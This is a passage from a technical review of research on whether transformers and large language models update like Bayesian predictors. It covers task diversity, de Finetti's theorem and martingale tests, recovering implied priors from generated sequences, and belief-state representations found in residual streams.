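Below the threshold, the small transformers' predictions first moved towards those of ridge regression and then back towards those of the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues call this transient generalisation and found it in regression, in a classification task, and in a task where the network predicts the colours of balls from an urn. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced it in Markov chains with only eight training tasks.

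Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and the reversal by treating training as a gradual choice between the two predictors. In outline,

log odds of memorising = (effective amount of data) × (its advantage in loss) − (its extra complexity).

The memorising predictor is more complex because it has to store every task. Early in training there is little data, so this extra complexity outweighs the predictor's lower loss, and the network generalises. The lower loss counts for more as data accumulate, and eventually the network memorises. With more tasks, memorising takes more storage and reduces the loss by less. If the extra complexity doubled and the reduction in loss halved, for example, the switch would take four times as much effective data. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time to switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and found this in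 their experiments.

Their model has three fitted parameters and mixes the two predictors according to these odds. It predicts the transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the transformer's weights. However, the odds only describe how the outputs change during training, and the transformer need not calculate anything like them.

The account also suggests that with any finite number of tasks, enough training should eventually favour memorising if the network has room for it. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold, but they could train for only a limited time. We can't tell from these experiments whether their threshold is permanent or just marks where memorising becomes very slow.

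### Bayesian with respect to which prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. The same predictions are Bayesian with a normal prior over tasks, so whether the transformer counts as Bayesian depends on which prior is meant.

Agreement with Bayesian predictions is evidence that a transformer predicts as a Bayesian would only when a single prior accounts for its predictions after many different histories. If we can choose the prior after seeing the prediction, then after heads, tails, heads, any predicted probability of heads between 0 and 1 is correct under some prior. A prior concentrated near 0.9, for example, gives a prediction near 0.9.

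A Bayesian predictor with any prior over coins must give a sequence of flips the same probability regardless of their order, a property called exchangeability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If a predictor gives exchangeable probabilities to sequences of every length, its predictions match those of a Bayesian with some prior over sources of independent data. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model treats such data in a Bayesian way without knowing its prior.

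### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a test from one consequence of exchangeability. Take the Bayesian coin predictor after heads, tails, heads, when it gives heads a probability of 3/5. Now let it generate the next toss from its own prediction. With probability 3/5 it produces heads, and its prediction rises to 2/3. With probability 2/5 it produces tails, and its prediction falls to 1/2. The average new prediction is

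3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5,

the same as before. A generated toss contains no new evidence about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of predictions with this property a martingale.

Another predictor might also start at 3/5 but move to 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Its average prediction after one toss is 0.65, so generating tosses makes it favour heads more strongly on average, although it has learned nothing. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". If researchers running a clinical trial used a language model to fill in the results of patients they had not yet observed, the invented results could shift the estimated effect of the treatment.

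A predictor can pass the test without being Bayesian. Suppose it always moves a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If it gives heads a probability of 3/5, it moves to 0.68 after heads or 0.48 after tails, and the average weighted by its own probabilities is still 3/5. But starting from 1/2, it reaches 0.48 after heads then tails, and 0.52 after tails then heads. Under any prior over coins, both orders would lead to the same prediction.

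Falck and colleagues gave language models a set of observations, had them generate many continuations, and tested these for two properties expected of a Bayesian predictor. The average generated value should stay the same along the sequence, and each value should be related to the next one in the same way as to later ones. They compared the results with the range produced by a reference Bayesian predictor. The three experiments together covered versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

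| Data in the prompt | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin | 50 | mostly within the Bayesian range over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception; more deviations over 100 |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | clear deviations in all the models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | deviations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

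Falck and colleagues also measured how much the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. In the coin task, it shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian predictor, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They concluded that their experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

Long continuations can exaggerate small faults. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step would have a 39% chance of at least one lapse in 50 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers, so the deviations are probably more than occasional slips. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coin flips because of instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. That would fit the proof from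 average loss, which covers training to predict data from a task distribution but not instruction tuning.

The test is also limited because it assumes a prior over exchangeable data only. Internet text also contains alternating sequences, trends and lists that people made up. A Bayesian with a prior over all of these might expect the next value in a list to differ from the one after it, and would fail the test. The experiments therefore count against the claim that the models treat the data as independent draws from an unknown source, but they don't rule out Bayesian prediction with a wider prior. That possibility is much harder to test because nobody can write the prior down.

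### How much order-dependence costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They argue that the size of the error matters more, and measure it as the extra log loss relative to the Bayesian prediction.

Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.55 when it sees the tosses in one order and 0.65 when it sees them in another. The model fails an exact test of exchangeability, but its average extra loss is only 0.008 bits per toss, and averaging the two predictions would remove that loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss always equals the error of the prediction averaged over orders plus a further loss from relying on a single order.

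After 256 tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the larger 14B version. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every outcome's probability away from zero. If biases were uniformly distributed, always predicting 1/2 would give an extra loss of about 0.28 bits. The models were less accurate with short prompts and more possible outcomes. With four observations of a four-way choice, the 7B model's extra loss was 0.116 bits, even after averaging over orders.

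With so many tosses, a predictor that copies the observed frequency also comes close to the Bayesian answer. Short prompts are more informative, and on those the models were closer to a Bayesian with a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior than to the observed frequencies. But they were almost as close to a Bayesian with a uniform prior. In the coin task, the difference was at most 0.017 bits after four tosses and had practically vanished after 64. The predictions are therefore evidence of some smoothing of the frequencies, but they provide little evidence about which prior produced it.

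Chlon and colleagues trace the order-dependence to positional encodings. When they changed the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example had the same starting position, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions became slightly worse. In small transformers they trained from scratch, the variance was zero to within rounding error without positional encodings, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with any of four common encodings.

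Chlon and colleagues designed these small networks so that order could affect them only through the encoding, which makes the zero less informative than it looks. In a typical language model, each position can also attend only to earlier positions, which gives order another way to influence the result. The variance in Qwen2.5-7B was about 0.005, so its predictions typically varied by about seven percentage points. If the variances are comparable, as they seem to be, the small networks' predictions varied by at most about a tenth of a point. An encoding makes order-dependence possible, but how much order matters must also depend on what the network learned in training.

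As of 2026, the evidence from both sides is compatible, because the language models tested can predict simple data almost as well as a Bayesian even though their predictions are not exactly exchangeable. Small errors at each step can build up when a model generates a long sequence from its own output, which would explain why a model might do well on Chlon and colleagues' measure but fail the martingale test. The models tested are small or old by current standards, so the newest models may make different errors.

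The question is also open for some networks trained on a known prior. Aswadi and colleagues discuss attempts to check a weaker form of the martingale condition in TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables. They report that these attempts have been inconclusive because the checks need so many generated sequences. They also say it is unknown whether their own method, which recovers a prior from such sequences, would work on general language models.

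### Language models without a known prior

When researchers train a transformer on tasks they have designed, they can calculate the correct prediction and measure the transformer's error. For a general language model, they have to assume a reference prior, as Samanta and colleagues did in *BayesBench*, or estimate one from the model's behaviour.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the second approach. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it examples answered in the manner of a particular personality, such as a narcissist. Apart from a term for direct changes to the network's activations, their model of its answers is

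log odds of answering in character = b + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples. The constant b represents the prior log odds of the personality, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly further examples lose their effect. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, in which the probability changes slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's probabilities, in settings left out of the fit.

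The formula summarises the behaviour well, but its fit is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than a match with a known posterior would be. Bigelow and colleagues choose b to fit the answers, so they can't check whether it is the right prior. They also fit α, which would be zero under Bayes' rule if every example were independent evidence of equal strength. With b = −4 and γ = 1, the odds would become even after four examples if α were 0, but only after 16 if α were 0.5. Fitting α therefore lets the formula match answers that depart from the simplest Bayesian model. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual answers, and an average can follow a smooth Bayesian curve even if the answers to individual prompts do not.

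## How much of an agent's prior and posterior can its behaviour reveal?

Any single prediction is correct under some prior, so it can't show which prior an agent has. More predictions narrow down the possible priors, but they fix the prior only if the agent matches a particular Bayesian predictor after every possible history, not just after one history or typical histories.

### One history

Suppose one Bayesian predictor has a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), over a coin's bias, and another has a Beta(10,10) prior, which favours nearly fair coins. After h heads and t tails, the Beta(10,10) predictor gives heads a probability of (10+h)/(20+h+t).

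| Tosses so far | Beta(1,1) | Beta(10,10) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads | 2/3 | 11/21, or 0.524 |
| heads, tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| five heads | 6/7, or 0.857 | 3/5 |

Testing only the opening prediction, or only the prediction after heads and tails, would reveal no difference between the two.

The next prediction depends only on the mean of the posterior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show that a longer forecast depends on more than the mean. In their example, the parts of a system all have the same unknown probability of failure, θ, with a mean of 0.1. If θ is certainly 0.1, four parts all fail together in one case out of 10,000. If θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, this happens more than six times as often. In general, a forecast of the next k outcomes depends on the first k moments of the posterior, which are the averages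 of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^k.

We can also recover these moments from a network that predicts one toss at a time by varying the history. The probability of two heads in a row is the predicted probability of heads before any tosses multiplied by the predicted probability of heads after one head. This gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the uniform prior and 1/2 × 11/21 = 0.262 for Beta(10,10), which are the averages of θ² under the two priors.

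### Typical histories

Agreement over many ordinary episodes is much stronger evidence, but it can miss differences that appear only after unusual sequences. Suppose one Bayesian is certain that every coin is fair, and another thinks that one coin in 1,000 has two heads and the rest are fair. After any tail, both predict heads with probability 0.5. After three heads and no tails, their probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.504, and after ten heads and no tails, they are 0.5 and 0.753.

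A fair coin lands heads on its first ten flips in about one episode out of 1,024. A test on 500 episodes with fair coins therefore has a 61% chance of including no such run. The two predictors would look almost identical on average, although only one has a prior that includes two-headed coins.

### Every history

The exact form of de Finetti's theorem covers infinite sequences. For an exchangeable predictor, there is exactly one prior distribution Π over the bias for which

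P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dΠ(θ)

for every sequence of every length n, where h is the number of heads.

Setting h = n = m in the formula gives the probability of m heads in the first m tosses, which is the average of θ^m, or the prior's m-th moment. De Finetti pointed this out in a 1928 paper, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. For the uniform prior, the moments are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while for Beta(10,10) they begin 1/2, 11/42, 1/7. Only one distribution between 0 and 1 can have a given complete list of moments, so only one prior fits the predictions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after every history to which the predictor gives nonzero probability.

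So an exchangeable predictor's predictions after unbroken runs of heads determine all its other predictions. In practice, such runs can be rare. Under a Beta(10,10) prior, about one episode in 6,900 starts with 20 heads in a row.

We also have to know that the predictor is exchangeable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for this. First, the order of past outcomes must not affect the prediction. Second, swapping the next two outcomes must not affect their joint probability. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 9/10 on the second, whatever the first result, meets the first condition but isn't exchangeable, because it gives heads-tails a probability of 0.05 and tails-heads 0.45.

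If a network predicts heads with probability (h+1)/(n+2) after every history of n flips with h heads, its implied prior must be uniform. De Finetti described this formula as "frequently used (and even abused)", because it is exact only for the uniform prior.

### Episodes of limited length

Networks train on episodes of limited length, which limits what we can learn about the prior from their predictions. In de Finetti's formula, the probability of any sequence of T tosses is the average over the prior of a polynomial in θ of degree T, so it depends only on the prior's first T moments.

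For example, a prior containing two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.211 and 0.789, has the same first three moments as the uniform prior (1/2, 1/3 and 1/4). The two priors therefore give identical predictions throughout an episode of three tosses. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss, where the probability of heads after three heads is 0.800 under the uniform prior and 0.778 under the two-coin prior. For an episode of 20 tosses, a prior with eleven suitably chosen and weighted coins gives exactly the same predictions as the uniform prior.

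Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied how well we can recover the distribution of biases across many coins from only t tosses of each. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Two distributions can agree on their first t moments and still be at least 1/(2t) apart, or 0.025 for 20 tosses. With enough coins, their method's error is at most about π/t, or 0.16 for 20 tosses. So predictions over 20 tosses show the broad shape of the prior but can miss its fine detail.

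Researchers can find more moments by running a network for longer than its training episodes, but the additional moments depend on how the network generalises to longer episodes.

A predictor that is exchangeable only up to some length may also have no exact prior. Suppose a bag holds one white and one black ball, and we draw both. White-black and black-white each have a probability of 1/2, but no mixture of coins gives zero probability to both two heads and two tails. The mismatch is smaller for the first part of a long sequence. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) gives a bound by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, which for coins is 4k/n for the first k of n tosses. If a predictor is exchangeable over 1,000 tosses, some Bayesian predictor matches its probabilities for the first ten to within 0.04.

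### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

In a July 2026 paper, Aswadi and colleagues try to recover a trained transformer's prior and posterior from its predictions alone. They argue that the usual approach, comparing the transformer's predictions with those of known Bayesian predictors, is fragile.

Their example is a regression task with two hidden weights, where the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise. The only observation so far has inputs (1, 1) and an output of 1, so the weights probably add up to about 1. With a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight is probably close to zero but may be large. The most likely explanations are then that one weight is large and the other is close to zero, so the posterior has separate peaks on either side of the same mean. For a new input of (1, −1), both priors therefore give an average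 prediction of 0, but the most likely outputs are near 0 under the normal prior and away from 0, on either side, under the spike-and-slab prior.

Comparing average predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did, can't separate these two posteriors. Comparing full distributions over the next output would separate them here, but for coins even that distribution depends only on the posterior mean. Aswadi and colleagues conclude that different posteriors can produce identical predictions. For exchangeable data, de Finetti's theorem shows that the predictions must differ after some history, so the weakness they identify comes from comparing predictions on a limited set of prompts.

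Their own method, predictive Monte Carlo, also uses nothing but next-step predictions, but it gathers them from many long sequences. For a coin, it works as follows:

1. Give the transformer a prompt of observed tosses, or an empty prompt to recover the prior.
2. Choose the next toss at random, using the transformer's predicted probabilities, and add it to the sequence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the sequence is several hundred tosses long.
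4. Calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence. This is one sample of the bias.
5. Start again from the same prompt many times. The samples together approximate the posterior for that prompt, or the prior if the prompt was empty.

A Pólya urn shows why this works. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. After each draw, we return the ball along with another of the same colour. After w white and b black draws, the probability of drawing white is (1+w)/(2+w+b), the same formula as for the coin with a uniform prior. Fortini and Petrone explain that the share of white balls converges to a different value in each run, and that these values are distributed according to the prior. A transformer that generates tosses from its own Bayesian predictions behaves like this urn. The general result is a theorem of Joseph Doob, which *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) uses to justify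 a related method.

Aswadi and colleagues first tested a small transformer trained on coin tosses, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. After a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, the exact posterior is Beta(6,28), with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The prediction for the next toss gives only the mean. They then extended 1,000 sequences by 450 tosses each, and the resulting samples closely followed the whole posterior. Samples from an empty prompt closely followed the uniform prior.

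### Urns, regressions and Markov chains

They then applied the method to three families of task:

| Task family | Hidden task | Estimate from each generated sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | proportions of 12 colours | share of each colour |
| Regression | eight weights | least-squares fit |
| Markov chains | probabilities of moving between ten states | share of each transition, after adding 1 to every count |

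In the regression task, the program supplies random inputs and the transformer generates only the outputs. Markov chains aren't exchangeable, but Diaconis and Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for them. It applies when every state keeps recurring and a sequence's probability depends only on its first state and the number of transitions of each kind.

In the main demonstrations, the transformers trained on only eight urns, eight regression tasks or four Markov chains. In each family, the recovered prior matched those few tasks rather than the broad distribution they were drawn from. When the prompt came from one of the training tasks, the recovered posterior matched that of a Bayesian with the training tasks as its prior. The match was looser for Markov chains, which have 90 free probabilities to recover. Their reference posterior also left out the evidence in the first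 state of each prompt.

With more training tasks, the recovered posterior moved towards that of a Bayesian with the broad prior, consistent with the earlier results on task diversity. For urns, the recovered posterior showed this shift, but the transformer's predictions over the 16-ball prompts did not. Aswadi and colleagues note that the transformer stays closer to the memorising predictor early in a sequence. Their generated sequences run to 255 balls, so the recovered posterior also reflects later predictions. If early and late predictions follow different priors, neither prior describes all of the network's predictions.

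The method gave no clear answer for one set of prompts. A regression transformer trained on eight tasks received eight examples from a new task, and the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising Bayesian. The authors offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. The transformer may actually differ from both Bayesians on unfamiliar tasks, or its predictions may violate the conditions the method requires, in which case the samples don't come from any posterior.

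### When the method is valid

Predictive Monte Carlo produces samples whether or not the network has an implied prior. The samples are meaningful only if the predictions converge as the generated sequence gets longer. Exchangeability guarantees this, and so does the martingale property from the previous section. Weaker conditions allow the average prediction to drift, provided the drift dies away fast enough.

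Aswadi and colleagues didn't test any of these conditions on their transformers. When the samples match a known posterior, the match is good evidence that the method worked. But the method is most useful when the posterior is unknown, and researchers would then need to check the conditions. Ordinary training doesn't enforce exchangeability exactly, and *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) notes that even statisticians who design prediction rules by hand find exchangeability hard to achieve outside well-known cases.

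Predictions that settle down don't guarantee Bayesian updating, either. The earlier predictor, which always moves a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome, has the martingale property, and its prediction ends up near 0 or near 1 in a long generated sequence. If it starts from 1/2, half of the sequences end near 0 and half near 1. The method would therefore yield a prior in which every coin always lands heads or always lands tails. A Bayesian with that prior would be certain of heads after seeing one head, but this predictor gives heads a probability of only 0.6, and 40% of its continuations end in almost unbroken tails.

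We can detect this kind of failure by recovering both the prior and the posterior and checking whether the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. The transformer trained on coins passed this check on the prompts the authors tried.

### What the complete law leaves open

Even if we knew a network's prediction after every history, we couldn't tell which hidden variables it tracks. Suppose half of all coins come from factory A, where the biases follow Beta(1,2), and half from factory B, where they follow Beta(2,1). Across all the coins, the biases are then uniformly distributed. After three heads, a Bayesian agent that tracks the factory assigns probability 0.8 to the coin having come from B, and also 0.8 to the next toss being heads. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the bias and no variable for the factory makes the same prediction about the next toss after every history.

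There may be no hidden variable. The Pólya urn has no fixed bias, since its contents change with every draw, yet its draws have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias. Fortini and Petrone explain that, for de Finetti, exchangeability describes the information of the person making the predictions, not the process that generates the data. On this view, a parameter such as the bias is only a tool for getting from past observations to predictions.

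We also cannot use the complete law to infer anything about how an agent stores its information. For example, the recorder and the counter from the earlier comparison store information differently but have the same implied prior and posteriors.

### Why actions reveal less than predictions

A predictor trained with log loss does best by reporting its actual probability. Losses with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules (Polson and Zantedeschi). An agent that acts without reporting probabilities only has to choose the better option, so different probabilities can lead to the same behaviour.

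Suppose an agent guesses heads or tails before each toss of a coin and earns 1 for a correct guess. With either a Beta(1,1) or a Beta(10,10) prior, the best guess is whichever side has come up more often so far. Two agents with these priors will therefore make the same guesses after every possible history, provided they break ties in the same way. Their guesses can't reveal which prior each agent has, although their predicted probabilities would differ after one toss.

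Other choices reveal more. After one head, we could offer each agent a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. An agent that maximises its expected winnings buys the ticket if its prior is Beta(1,1), because its probability of heads is now 0.667, but refuses if its prior is Beta(10,10), because its probability is 0.524. By offering tickets at many prices, we could measure an agent's probability of heads as precisely as we liked.

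Exploration can also reveal how uncertain an agent is. Suppose an agent has two pulls left and can choose between an untried arm and an arm known to pay 1 with probability 0.55. If its prior for the untried arm is Beta(1,1), trying that arm first gives an expected total of 1.108, compared with 1.10 for staying with the known arm. If the prior is Beta(10,10), trying it first gives only 1.05, because one success wouldn't be enough to make it the better arm. Both priors give the untried arm the same expected reward on the next pull, so the difference in behaviour comes from the agent's uncertainty about that arm.

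These inferences assume that we know what the agent is trying to maximise. An agent that had a uniform prior but weighted losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would also refuse the ticket at 0.6. For a meta-learned agent, researchers know which reward they used in training, but the agent's choices may not maximise it, as with the RL² agents that stuck to the safe arm. Ordinary episodes may also never show how an agent would respond to evidence it doesn't collect.

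### Is an implied prior a belief?

On one reading, "belief" in a system of this kind means only having the right implied prior and posterior. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the mathematical basis for this reading in strong terms, calling coherent exchangeable prediction "equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown law". Aswadi and colleagues similarly describe their method as reading a transformer's beliefs without inspecting its internals.

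This reading makes claims about belief testable. The claim that the transformer believes the coin's bias is about 0.18, give or take 0.06, predicts how its predictions would change with further tosses, and is false if they change differently. The transformer's prior can also differ from the one the researchers intended, as when a transformer trained on eight urns turns out to have a prior containing only those eight. But a network whose predictions depend on the order of the tosses has no exact prior over coins, so on this reading its beliefs about the bias are at best approximate.

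The objection is that an implied prior describes a function from histories to predictions, not a state of the system. In the coin experiment, the transformer responded to the prompt with a single probability for the next toss. Researchers then obtained the posterior by generating 1,000 sequences of 450 further tosses and summarising them. These samples can't show whether the transformer contained anything corresponding to that distribution beforehand, because they would be the same either way.

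A defender can point out that the network's state after the prompt determines how it would respond to every continuation, so the implied posterior is a fact about that state. But the same is true of the recorder, whose list of tosses determines all its later predictions. If a belief has to be a separate part of the system that produces its predictions, behaviour can't establish that the network has one, so researchers have to examine its internal activity.

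## What do transformers compute internally when their predictions are Bayesian?

A transformer could match the Bayes-optimal agent's predictions by computing a posterior, by counting through its input again before each prediction, or in some other way. Mikulik and colleagues compared the memory states of recurrent networks with the states of the Bayes-optimal agent. Transformers have a different kind of memory, so this comparison must be adapted before it can be informative about them.

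### Simulation for a network that keeps its whole input

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at the position of each token, or item of input. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The transformer predicts the next token from the final list at the latest position.

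To process the next token, the transformer may need anything it has computed at any position. Its full state therefore includes a code for every token in order, like the recorder's list of tosses, so it never merges two histories. If its outputs are Bayesian, this full state maps to the Bayesian's state. There is no reverse map when the Bayesian merges histories, as it does for coins. Testing for two-way simulation therefore gives the same result for every such transformer, whatever it has learned.

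The residual stream at the latest position is more useful to study because it has a fixed length and could be nearly the same after two different histories. But the next position's residual stream also depends on what attention retrieves from earlier positions, so the latest one isn't a state in the state-machine sense.

A transformer's depth also limits step-by-step updating. Each position can read only what earlier positions computed in lower layers, so a four-layer transformer can't pass a belief through ten tokens one position at a time. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes an "unrolled version" of the belief-updating machine as its target.

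Researchers can still test whether a single simple function maps the residual stream to the Bayesian belief state after every history. They can also change the part of the residual stream that the function reads and check whether the prediction changes to match the new belief. These tests don't show how the network computes the belief from the tokens.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's most likely letter with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

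An observer who sees only the letters has a belief state of three probabilities, one for each state. To update it, the observer adjusts the probabilities for a possible move between states, multiplies each by the chance that its state emits the observed letter, and rescales them to sum to 1. If the probabilities start equal, seeing an A changes them to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would then change them to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B would change them to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

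Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Updating on each letter shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller region, and repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The theory therefore predicts a detailed shape that researchers can look for in the network.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It read sequences of up to ten letters and trained only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues then recorded its activations a for every possible input and used linear regression to fit

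b ≈ Wa + c,

where b is the correct belief state, W is a matrix and c is a list of constants. When they applied this map to the final layer's activations, the points formed the predicted fractal.

The fractal appeared gradually during training, as the error of the linear map fell. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a linear map doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

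### Belief or just the next prediction?

Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network represents more than its next prediction. The probability that the next letter is A is

p(A) = 0.11375 + 0.65875 × (belief in A's state),

with matching formulas for B and C. Anyone who knows the process can therefore work out the whole belief state from the network's output. If the predictions are accurate, they already contain the fractal, and the internal finding is mainly that a linear map can recover it from the activations.

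For this reason, Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts partway through must work out where each group of three begins. This gives 36 possible belief states, many with the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions.

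No single layer of the transformer represented the RRXOR beliefs well, and the regression succeeded only when it received the activations of all layers together. This is weaker evidence for a compact belief state, since a regression with more inputs can fit more patterns. Good prediction also doesn't require representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

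Linear maps can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the Bayes-optimal loss. In the setting with the clearest evidence about the hidden state, a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But a linear map from an untrained transformer had nearly the same error (a divergence of 0.032, against 0.029 for the trained one), and a map from the last four tokens did slightly better than either. This resembles the reservoir effect in recurrent networks. The study is small and doesn't overturn Shai and colleagues' finding that their fractal emerged during training, but it shows why an untrained network is a necessary control.

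### How attention approximates the update

Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated this in single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*.

In such a network, attention reads only the codes of the earlier tokens. The beliefs at earlier positions don't exist until the layer has finished, so the network can't update the previous belief. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention instead approximates

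P(S_d) + Σ_s [P(S_d | z_s) − P(S_d)],

where S_d is the hidden state at the current position d and z_s is the token at position s. The sum starts from the probabilities before any evidence. For each token, it adds the change that this token would cause if it were the only one observed. For Mess3, the correction from a token n places back shrinks in proportion to (1−3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each other state.

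A Bayesian multiplies evidence together, so adding up separate corrections gives a different answer. Take one of the settings they studied, where x is 0.15 and each state emits its favourite letter with probability 0.6. After a run of As, the probabilities for A's favoured state are:

| Letters so far | Bayesian belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
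| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a very long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Before the MLP, the activations form a different fractal from that of the true beliefs, and the formula predicts this fractal well over a middle range of settings. The MLP then transforms the activations so that they form the fractal of the true beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues don't work out how it does this.

The account also correctly predicted that networks with one attention head would fail when x is greater than 1/3. In that case, 1−3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign from one position to the next. A single attention head, which weights information from different positions, can't produce this pattern because its weights can't be negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, one head added the positive corrections and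 the other added the negative ones, and the network recovered the expected solution.

This is much stronger evidence about the update than a linear map alone, because it covers the attention weights and the vectors they combine. It also shows that a network can reach nearly the right belief at every position without ever computing a belief from the previous one. The result may not apply to deeper transformers, which could use partial beliefs from earlier positions.

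### Changing the belief inside the network

A linear map might recover a belief that the network never uses. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the predictions change accordingly.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained a transformer on two random processes that respond to each other's outputs. A linear map recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the residual stream. The researchers then replaced one belief with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, which closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the Bayesian prediction for the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

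Storing the beliefs separately also saves space. For five interacting processes of the kind studied, each with nine combined states, a full joint distribution needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while separate distributions need 5 × 8 = 40. This loses no information here, because the joint belief is always the product of the separate ones. The number of directions in which the activations varied closely matched the number expected for separate distributions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already reported such a format for processes that don't interact. So a network that contains the Bayesian's belief state may store it in a different form from the one in the textbook calculation.

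Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six general language models. They gave each language model 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, on which it had not been trained. After enough letters, linear maps from the activations recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities do.

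Some of this accuracy reflects general structure in the activations, since the maps also scored well on letters with only short-range patterns. The models' outputs were less impressive than their activations. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief, the predictions moved towards those it implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But a belief determines the next-letter probabilities, so the inserted belief might have affected the predictions only through those probabilities. So they also changed the belief without changing the next prediction, and could still detect the change in later layers. They say it is unresolved whether this extra information affects predictions at later positions.

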